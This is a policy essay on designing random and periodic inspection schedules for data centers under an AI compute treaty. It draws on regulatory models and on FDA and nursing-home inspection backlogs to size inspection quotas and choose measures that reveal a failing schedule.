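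A rotation deters violations and keeps the inspectors' information up to date. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) studies a regulator who values both.

In the model, a firm provides a service of high or low quality. Effort makes high quality more likely, but quality changes at random even with full effort. The public can't see quality directly, and the firm's income depends on its reputation, which is the public's belief about its quality. An inspection reveals the true quality to everyone. The regulator wants full effort at all times and also benefits from knowing the quality, for example because parents can then choose better schools.

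Let T be the time until the next inspection, r the rate at which the firm discounts future income, λ the speed at which quality can change and k the cost of effort. The firm makes full effort if, at every moment between inspections:

Average of e^(−(r+λ)T) ≥ q, where q = k(r+λ)/λ

A distant inspection gives the firm less incentive to exert effort now, because the firm discounts the future and today's quality may not last until the inspection. With fixed dates, the incentive condition is therefore hardest to meet just after an inspection. If the dates are close enough together to meet it at that point, they provide more incentive than necessary for the rest of the interval. Random inspections with a constant hazard rate can meet the condition exactly at every moment, so they ensure effort at the lowest inspection cost.

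But a regulator learns almost nothing new by inspecting a firm again right away, since quality has had little time to change. A regulator who values information enough will therefore leave each firm alone for a while after an inspection. The best policy, if it isn't purely periodic, starts with this quiet period. When the period ends, the firm faces a set chance of immediate inspection and, if it isn't inspected then, a constant chance per unit of time afterward. Varas and colleagues explain that a regulator could run this policy with two lists. Recently inspected firms stay on a protected list for a fixed time. The regulator then inspects some of them and moves the others to an open list, from which it draws firms at random.

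To see what a quiet period costs, suppose that r + λ is 0.4 a year and q is one-third. These values are chosen so that a constant hazard needs exactly the 40 visits a year of the illustration. The formulas in the paper then give:

| Quiet period | Chance of a visit when it ends | Hazard afterward | Visits a year for 200 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 20% a year | 40 |
| 1 year | 25% | 20% a year | 42 |
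| 2 years | 61% | 20% a year | 51 |
| 2.75 years | 100% | None | 73 |

The last row is a purely periodic schedule. It needs almost twice as many visits as a constant hazard to provide the same incentive, while a one-year quiet period adds only two visits.

In this model, purely random visits are best if the regulator has no direct use for the information they produce, whereas periodic visits are best if that information is valuable and firms need little incentive. Varas and colleagues expect fines and other punishments to shift the balance toward periodic visits, because deterrence would then depend less on inspections. They also mention a real example of mixing the two approaches in Britain, where the schools inspectorate Ofsted is supposed to visit each school at least once in a four-year cycle.

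A treaty inspectorate has both aims, so the model supports some mixture, but I don't think it supports a quiet period after each visit. The model allows a quiet period because neglect has lasting effects. If a school stops trying this year, its quality may still be low when inspectors come next year. But if a state removes chips for a training run and then returns them, the site looks the same as it did at the last inspection. Ball and Knoepfle also find that a quiet period can be useful when inspections miss shirking until evidence has built up, but a count can reveal 5,000 missing chips on the day they leave. A data center schedule therefore needs some chance of a visit from the first day after the previous one, and a guaranteed visit at the end of the interval.

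The model's other assumptions hold to different degrees. A state may care much less about its reputation than a firm that depends on customers, and inspectors can't learn everything about a site by counting sampled chips. The regulator also has to keep to its announced policy. Varas and colleagues point out that this is easier for a regulator that inspects many firms, because it can commit to inspecting a certain fraction of them in every period. The members of an AI treaty could likewise check that inspectors had used the whole reserve, even if the sites stayed secret until the visits.

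### Ways to randomize the dates

Inspectors can make a rotation less predictable in several ways without setting up a separate reserve. The table compares these methods for 200 sites. Each uses 40 visits a year, except the one with rising chances, which uses about 39.

| Method | Chance of a visit in the first year after a visit | Longest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Same date every five years | 0 | 5 years |
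| Random date within a fixed year of the cycle | 0 | Almost 6 years |
| New hidden order in every five-year cycle | 2% | Almost 10 years |
| Rising chances with a ten-year limit | 6% | 10 years |
| Secret gap of any length up to ten years | 10% | 10 years |
| Reserve of 20 visits that count toward the deadline | 10% | About 7 years |
| Constant hazard | 18% | None |

Random dates within a window are easy to organize and prevent a host from preparing for a particular week, but the host still knows the four years in which no visit is due. Hiding which panel a site belongs to helps more, but only until the site is visited.

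If the chance of inspection rises with each year since the last visit, every site faces some risk at all times. Inspectors might set the chance at 6% in the first year after a visit, 11% in the second and five percentage points more in each later year. Only 3% of gaps would then exceed ten years, and a strict ten-year limit would add less than half a visit a year. As a precedent from maintenance planning, *Random inspection schedules with non-decreasing intensity* (1992) proves that there is a cheapest random schedule for detecting a failure when the inspection rate may rise over time but never fall. The comparison with a treaty is loose, however, because a state, unlike a failing machine, can choose to start a diversion in the year when a visit is least likely.

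Inspectors can make visits even less predictable by varying the cycle length. After each visit, they secretly draw the time until the next one, with every length between zero and ten years equally likely. The average is five years, so the quota stays at 40. A site has a 10% chance of a visit in the first year, and the chance rises each year it goes unvisited. The range has to start near zero, because a range of four to six years would again leave a long period after each visit with no risk of inspection.

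The counted reserve offers the same 10% in the first year with a maximum gap about three years shorter, but the random draws miss half the sites. Those sites get their visit at the deadline, which the host can calculate. Inspectors could bring each of these visits forward by a random time of up to a year, which would add about two visits annually. With that change, the reserve seems the best of these methods for a treaty that has to promise a maximum gap. Ten to 20 random visits out of 40 look reasonable. A larger reserve would make more sense if the treaty provided no cameras or logs between visits.

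### Objections from the inspected side

Hosts would object to the disruption. A rotation lets an operator plan escorts and maintenance around a known year, while a random visit may fall during an urgent repair or a customer's launch. The reserve doesn't increase the total number of visits, but it distributes them less evenly. With 20 random visits a year, about one of the 200 sites would get two. A limit of three random visits per site per year would reassure hosts and would almost never matter, since across all 200 sites, one would reach it only about once in 30 years.

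Inspectors could also agree to come only on certain dates. Inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear authority, already visited the German fuel stores every three months, and IAEA inspectors could have joined them without saying in advance which visits they would join. Avenhaus and Krieger calculate that with one surprise visit a year, limiting it to those dates would raise the average detection time from 4.4 months to 5.5 if the operator couldn't observe inspections. If the operator could, it would stay at six months. They also point out in their 2020 book that a model may schedule an inspection for 2:17 on a Sunday morning, when nobody can let the inspectors in. Keeping to working hours would lose little at a data center, because a state can't usually move thousands of chips out and back over a weekend.

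Some hosts would suspect that "random" visits were aimed at them. The traditional answer, which Avenhaus and Krieger quote from a 1983 article in the IAEA's journal, compares inspections with airport security, where officers check bags without suspecting any particular passenger. That answer works only if hosts believe that the draw is fair, and the inspectorate can't prove this by publishing the list in advance. A joint draw would solve the problem:

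1. The inspectorate chooses a secret random number and publishes a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that prevents it from changing the number later.
2. The state publishes a random number of its own.
3. A public formula combines the two numbers and selects the sites, so only the inspectorate knows the result.
4. After the visits, the inspectorate reveals its number, and the state checks the hash and repeats the calculation.

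Neither side can influence the result of the draw. If each quarter has its own draw, revealing a past quarter's number discloses nothing about future visits. Challenge inspections should have a separate quota so that nobody can disguise a challenge inspection as a randomly drawn one, or the reverse.

How much notice to give is the hardest point to settle. Hosts need time to arrange escorts and protect trade secrets, but long notice also gives them time to bring chips back. Ball and Knoepfle note that American workplace-safety law prohibits advance notice unless the workplace has to make special preparations. A data center with customers' data on its screens would probably qualify for that exception. Under the German plan, the IAEA would arrive unannounced unless surveillance covered the time between the notice and the inspectors' arrival, in which case it would give 24 hours' notice. Inspectors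 would then review the recordings to confirm that nothing undeclared had happened.

The same exchange would suit data centers. Inspectors could give the host several days' notice at sites where they had reliable cameras at every exit. At other sites, notice would have to be shorter than the time needed to return and reinstall any chips that had been removed. Inspectors could also tell the state when they would arrive in the country but name the site only on arrival, so the government could prepare visas and escorts without warning any particular data center.

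## A six-year schedule worked through, and signs that one is failing

Initial visits, return visits, random visits and growth revisits all count against the same quota, so a planner has to total them for each year. Suppose the state in the illustration starts with its 200 sites, declares 25% more each year and closes none. Inspectors visit every new site in the year it joins the list, work through the original 200 at 40 a year, and return to each site five years after its first visit. The 25% is an assumption, since nobody knows how fast a declared list would grow.

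| Year | Sites at the start | New sites | First visits to the original 200 | Return visits | Visits needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 50 | 40 | 0 | 90 |
| 2 | 250 | 62 | 40 | 0 | 102 |
| 3 | 312 | 78 | 40 | 0 | 118 |
| 4 | 390 | 98 | 40 | 0 | 138 |
| 5 | 488 | 122 | 40 | 0 | 162 |
| 6 | 610 | 153 | 0 | 90 | 243 |

The number of visits rises by 13% to 17% a year until year six, when it jumps by 50%. Before then, the only older sites due each year are 40 of the originals. In year six, all 90 sites from year one come due again, including the 50 that were new at the time. Those 50 account for most of the 81 additional visits, and the other 31 come from having more new sites than in year five. With 10% growth the jump would be smaller, from 69 visits to 92.

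From then on, each year's work contains an echo of the work five years earlier. The need rises by 21% to 23% a year in years seven to ten, then by about a third in year eleven, when the visits of year six come due again. The jumps gradually fade, and the yearly need settles at a fixed share of the list. If g is the yearly growth of the list and C the number of years between visits:

Visits a year ÷ sites at the start of the year = g / (1 − (1 + g)^(−C))

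This is also the formula for the yearly payment on a loan with interest rate g and a term of C years. It gives 37% for 25% growth and a five-year interval, nearly twice the 20% required for a list of constant size. A planner who divided the number of sites by five would hire about half the inspectors required.

### Smoothing the jump

Inspectors can't postpone return visits without breaking the five-year promise, but they can make some of them early. Of the return visits due in year six, they could move seven to year four and 20 to year five. They would then move 11 visits from year seven to year six and two from year eight to year seven.

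| Year | Visits due | Rise | Visits after smoothing | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 118 | 16% | 118 | 16% |
| 4 | 138 | 17% | 145 | 23% |
| 5 | 162 | 17% | 182 | 26% |
| 6 | 243 | 50% | 227 | 25% |
| 7 | 293 | 21% | 284 | 25% |

The workload now grows at about the same rate as the list of sites from year four onward. This pattern lasts because the early visits also spread out the next round of returns. Inspectors only have to return to 40 sites after three or four years instead of five, and fast-growing sites are the obvious candidates.

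### Adding random visits, growth revisits and staff time

Under the schedule so far, no site faces another inspection for years after a visit. Suppose inspectors add a revisit reserve that gives each site a 5% yearly chance of a random visit, and that one site in 20 grows enough each year to trigger a revisit. Random visits and growth-triggered revisits would each add ten visits in year one and about 30 in year six. If a random visit restarts the five-year wait for a site's next scheduled visit, some later return visits become unnecessary, so the totals below are slightly too high.

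The staff-time estimates use 16 inspector-days for a first visit (four inspectors for four days), eight for a return or random visit, and 20 for a growth revisit, which is usually at a large site. These guesses fall within the OPCW's averages of 8 to 21 inspector-days for different kinds of chemical plant.

| Year | First and return visits, smoothed | Random visits | Growth revisits | Total visits | Inspector-days |
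|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 10 | 110 | 1,720 |
| 2 | 102 | 12 | 12 | 126 | 1,968 |
| 3 | 118 | 16 | 16 | 150 | 2,336 |
| 4 | 145 | 20 | 20 | 185 | 2,824 |
| 5 | 182 | 24 | 24 | 230 | 3,424 |
| 6 | 227 | 30 | 30 | 287 | 3,880 |

By year three, inspecting this one state would take more inspector-days than the roughly 2,200 the OPCW used for all its industry inspections worldwide in 2024. In year six, visits rise by 25% but staff time rises by only 13%, because return visits take half as long as first visits.

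An inspector can't spend every working day on site. Perrone (2026) reported in *Cyclospora outbreak followed years of declining FDA foreign inspections* that US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspectors who work abroad can spend half or more of their working time traveling. If each data center inspector managed 100 days on site a year, the state would need 17 inspectors in year one and 39 in year six. FDA officials estimate that a new food investigator needs about two years of training, according to *FDA Food Safety Inspections*, a January 2025 report by the US Government Accountability Office. If data center inspectors needed as long, the inspectorate would have to recruit in year four for the work of year six.

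### The same list with a fixed quota

Suppose the treaty fixes the quota at 90 visits a year, exactly what the basic schedule needs in year one. Inspectors would probably drop random visits and growth revisits first, because skipping them misses no deadline. Even without those visits, the quota is too small from year two onward, so inspectors have to choose between new sites and older ones. The table shows what each choice leaves overdue.

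| Year | Visits due | Visits made | Backlog at year's end | Overdue if new sites come first | Overdue if older sites come first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 90 | 0 | None | None |
| 2 | 102 | 90 | 12 | 12 original sites | 12 new sites |
| 3 | 118 | 90 | 40 | 40 original sites | 40 new sites |
| 4 | 138 | 90 | 88 | 80 original, 8 new | 88 new sites |
| 5 | 162 | 90 | 160 | 120 original, 40 new | 160 new sites |
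| 6 | 243 | 90 | 313 | 120 original, 103 new, 90 return visits | 313 new sites |

After six years, 41% of the 763 sites are overdue. If inspectors visit new sites first, they stop visiting the original sites altogether in year four and never reach 120 of them. If they visit older sites first, more than half of the 563 sites declared since the treaty began have never had an inspection. Under either rule, the state can predict which sites inspectors won't visit and put diverted chips there. Inspectors could avoid this by drawing lots among all the overdue sites, although the backlog would be just as large.

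### Overdue food inspections

American food inspection has followed a similar course. A 2011 law requires the FDA to inspect high-risk domestic food facilities at least every three years and other domestic food facilities at least every five. About 75,000 facilities fall under this rule. Since 2018 the agency has tracked a due date for each one, exactly three or five years after its last inspection. It adds facilities it has not inspected by their due date to the next year's workload, as in the table above.

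GAO reports that the FDA failed to inspect about 7% of the high-risk facilities due in fiscal year 2019, 40% in 2020 and 49% in 2021. For other facilities, the share missed rose from about 38% in 2020 to nearly 74% in 2021. Officials blamed a 35-day government shutdown and then the pandemic, and also described a years-long staff shortage. In July 2024, the FDA had 432 food investigators, 90% of its authorized number, and nearly a quarter of them were already eligible to retire.

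These figures make the record look better than it was, because the FDA counts attempted inspections as well as completed ones. Nearly a third of the domestic inspections it counted from 2018 to 2023 were attempts, in which an investigator arrived but couldn't inspect, often because the facility had closed for the season or permanently.

*FDA Food Safety Inspections of Domestic Food Facilities* (2025), a report by the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), identified 8,732 facilities that were seasonal or temporarily closed when the FDA came to inspect them. Of these, 88% had no physical inspection afterward in the seven years studied. A data center inspectorate should therefore restart a site's inspection interval only after a completed visit.

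The pandemic does not explain the whole shortfall. The FDA inspected 12,595 facilities in 2017 and 10,151 in 2023, a drop of 19%, while its list of facilities grew by more than 5,000. Spending on these inspections fell by 6%. Among facilities that operated continuously, the FDA missed the deadline for 26% of the high-risk ones and 34% of the others. Even with a sixth year to allow for the pandemic, it would have missed the deadline for 21% of the facilities that were not high-risk. HHS OIG calculated that the agency needed to make about 7,000 high-risk inspections a year but was making about 4,300. It also needed to make 11,000 inspections a year of other facilities but was making about 5,900.

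The target for foreign facilities was never realistic. The 2011 law required more inspections each year, rising to 19,200 in 2016, and the FDA treats that number as still in force. The FDA has never made more than 1,727 in a year. In 2023 its own analysts concluded that 4,695 would be the best number, given its other safety measures, but officials neither sent the analysis to Congress nor used it for planning. Perrone reports that foreign inspections fell another 17% in fiscal year 2025, to 1,140. The FDA had cut more than half of the staff who booked inspectors' travel, so inspectors had to make most of the arrangements themselves.

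In July 2026, companies recalled lettuce that the FDA traced to a farm in Mexico and linked to an outbreak of cyclospora, an intestinal parasite. Inspectors visited the farm about a month later, for the first time since 2019. Mexican authorities say they found no contamination there, and nobody can know whether an earlier visit would have prevented the outbreak.

The FDA's remedies have been partial. It offered bonuses for foreign trips and used video and records to assess some facilities remotely. It also eased the schedule for lower-risk facilities once, starting in fiscal year 2024, so that inspectors could visit overdue high-risk ones. GAO's *Food Safety* (2025), a web page that tracks the response to its report, shows that by June 2026 the agency had new procedures for confirming that a facility was open before a visit, but a working group was still studying how many foreign inspections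 the FDA needs. HHS OIG lists all four of its recommendations as unimplemented, including the one to inspect every facility on time, and expects the next update in January 2027.

### Overdue nursing home inspections

The maximum gap between inspections is much shorter for American nursing homes, at 15 months. State agencies carry out the inspections for the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge of public health insurance. During the pandemic, CMS told the agencies to focus on infection control. By 2024, 3,573 homes, nearly a quarter of the country's total, were overdue for inspection, according to the news site Courier Anywhere.

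The delays now vary widely between states. *Nursing Home Inspect* (Talbot, Groeger and Ornstein, 2017), a ProPublica database updated in August 2026, tracks the share of homes that have gone at least two years without a standard inspection. It was 86% in Alabama, 56% in Virginia and 47% in the District of Columbia, followed by Tennessee at 21%. An inspectorate that reported only an average for all its members could hide a complete breakdown in one of them.

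Shortages of money and staff are the main causes. CMS acknowledges in its *Fiscal Year 2026 (FY26) State Performance Standards System (SPSS) Guidance* (2026) that funding for the state agencies has not changed since fiscal year 2015. For fiscal year 2027, the president asked for about $50 million more, for a total of $487 million. The law guarantees every home an inspection, but even that request was meant to cover only 78% of mandatory inspections, according to LeadingAge, an association of providers of care for older people.

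Interruptions also disrupt work for longer than they last. The federal shutdown of late 2025 lasted 43 days, or 12% of a year, but CMS estimates that it affected about 20% of the fiscal year because the agencies needed time to resume normal work. CMS lowered several of its performance thresholds to match.

An agency can reduce a large backlog, though slowly, as Virginia has with its nursing home inspections. In November 2025, more than 200 of the state's 289 nursing homes were overdue. Scott (2026), in *Backlog of nursing home inspections starts to shrink*, reports that the number had fallen to 140 by October 2026 and the state plans to clear the rest by the end of 2027. The health department had lost many staff to retirement and burnout and had financial and management problems.

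Several changes helped, according to All Virginia News' *Virginia health department improves nursing home inspection backlog* (2026). The industry agreed to higher license fees to pay for more inspectors. The department cut training from a year to six months by taking trainees along on real inspections, and all the new staff who took their certification tests within six months passed. Inspectors also went first to homes with several allegations against them. Prioritizing by allegations suits data centers less well, because a site with no residents or visitors may produce no complaints.

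### Which promise should give way

If the quota of visits is fixed while the list of sites grows, inspectors will miss some commitment, and the treaty should specify in advance which one. The easiest concession is to allow longer gaps between visits to small sites. Suppose three-quarters of the sites are small, as in the earlier illustration, and the treaty lengthens their gap from five years to eight. With 90 visits a year, the backlog after six years falls from 313 to 208, which still leaves 27% of the list overdue.

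Lighter checks are another option. The FDA is trying one-day inspections, although former officials told Perrone that these are not equivalent to traditional ones, which can take a week or more when there are serious problems to document. CMS is testing a shorter inspection for nursing homes with consistently good results. Data center inspectors could replace some return visits with directed video walkthroughs. But replacing all 90 of the return visits due in year six would still leave 223 sites that nobody had ever visited, and video is least reliable at those. The statistics should count lighter checks separately, so that nobody mistakes them for full visits.

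Neither concession is enough by itself if the list keeps growing by a quarter each year. In year four, 98 new sites join the list, so initial visits alone exceed the quota of 90. The quota has to grow with the list unless the treaty raises the size at which a state must declare a site, which would remove small sites from view entirely.

A simple rule would allow one visit for each new site plus one for every four sites already on the list. In the example, this gives 100, 124, 156, 195, 244 and 305 visits in years one to six, slightly fewer than the full schedule needs in the first two years and slightly more afterward. If the list stopped growing at 200 sites, the quota would fall to 50, enough for 40 rotation visits and 10 random ones. Hosts could hardly call the quota an escalating burden, because it stays at about 0.4 visits per site per year as the list grows. A state could reduce its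 quota by merging sites on paper, so the rule needs a strict definition of a site.

The FDA's foreign target shows that a right to make more visits does not provide the money for them. One remedy, based on Virginia's license fees, is to charge operators a yearly fee for each declared site. Revenue would then rise with the workload, although new inspectors would still need time to train.

If members refuse to let the quota grow, inspectors should protect initial visits and a small revisit reserve, and lighten or delay return visits to small sites. The reserve matters even more during a backlog, because without it overdue small sites may have no chance of being visited. The FDA set a good example when it eased its schedule for lower-risk facilities but kept measuring its performance against the original five-year rule, so its statistics still showed the shortfall.

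### Measures that reveal trouble

The most obvious measure, the share of the quota that inspectors use, would not reveal the failure here. In the fixed-quota example, it stays at 100% for six years while the backlog grows to 313 sites. Better measures compare visits with the treaty's commitments.

| Measure | What it reveals | Can the inspectorate publish it? |
|---|---|---|
| Longest current gap | Whether any site has waited longer than the rules allow | Yes, without naming the site |
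| Share of sites, and of computing capacity, visited in the last year | How recent the inspectors' knowledge is | Yes, once a year |
| Delay of initial visits | Whether new sites are waiting too long | Yes, as an average and a maximum |
| Backlog | How many visits are past their due date | Yes, as a total |
| Hazard by time since the last visit | Whether a safe period has opened after visits | Only after correcting any weakness |
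| Share of visits refused or postponed | Whether hosts or inspectors are causing delays | Yes, by state and by cause |

Some of these measures reveal a problem much earlier than others. With the fixed quota, the backlog appears in year two, when 12 visits are late. If new sites are visited first, the longest current gap looks normal until year six, because even a healthy schedule leaves some original sites waiting almost five years for a visit. The share of sites visited in the past year falls to 12% by the end of year six, compared with about 35% under the full schedule. The share of computing capacity visited can't replace this measure, because visits to a few giant campuses could keep it high.

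A forecast is even more useful. By the end of year one, inspectors know that 90 return visits will fall due in year six. An inspectorate that keeps a due date for every site, as the FDA does, can add up the visits due in each of the next five years and compare them with the staff it expects to have. It has to guess the number of new sites, but the return visits alone would show the jump early enough to recruit for it.

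The hazard measure checks the random part of the schedule. Inspectors group the sites by years since their last visit and calculate the share of each group visited in the current year. With a 5% reserve, no group should be far below 5%. In year two, inspectors make 12 random visits from a list of 250 sites, at least 90 of which they visited the year before. A fair draw would have less than a 1% chance of missing all 90. If none of the 90 were drawn, auditors should ask whether inspectors had quietly used the reserve for overdue sites.

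The inspectorate should record who was responsible for each refused or postponed visit. A host that refuses entry is a different problem from an inspector who misses a flight, even though both leave the site uninspected. If a foreign firm refuses an inspection or ignores a notice of one, the FDA can put the firm on a list of companies whose products it may turn away at the border. An AI treaty could similarly provide for suspending deliveries of new chips to a site whose host refuses entry.

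CMS already grades the state agencies that inspect nursing homes on several measures of this kind. One is whether they visit each home within the maximum interval. Provider Magazine's *CMS Releases the FY26 Mission and Priority Document* gives that maximum as 15.9 months, with a goal of 12.9 months on average. At least 10% of inspections must begin outside normal hours, half of those on weekends, which makes the timing harder to predict. After serious findings, inspectors should return within 60 days. An agency that fails a measure must submit a correction plan, which CMS monitors every quarter.

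None of these measures shows whether inspectors are doing their visits well. The share of inspected food facilities where the FDA found significant violations fell from 1.8% in 2017 to 0.6% in 2023. Facilities may have become cleaner, or inspectors may have become less thorough, and HHS OIG recommended that the agency find out which. CMS checks the quality of nursing home inspections by sending a federal team to repeat some state inspections within 60 days. But such checks are easy to cut, and KFF's *A Closer Look at Deficiencies in Nursing Homes* reports that CMS planned fewer of them in fiscal year 2026 because of the shutdown. A data center inspectorate could have a second team repeat perhaps one visit in 20 and compare the chip counts.

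Publication helps the treaty's members see when they need to provide more money or press a state that refuses visits. ProPublica also names every overdue nursing home, which helps families choose one. Naming overdue data centers would add risk for little benefit. A government already knows when inspectors last visited each of its sites, but a company that diverts chips without its government's knowledge may know only about its own, and a published list could show it which others are overdue.

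The inspectorate should release its totals only after the year has ended, because a state could tell from a running count when few visits remained. Publishing a large backlog may encourage some states to risk a violation, but hiding it would also hide the need for more inspectors. The main exception to publishing is the plot of hazard against time since the last visit, because violators could use a gap in it to see exactly when they were safe. The inspectorate should give that plot to a small group of auditors appointed by the members, and publish it only after closing any gap.
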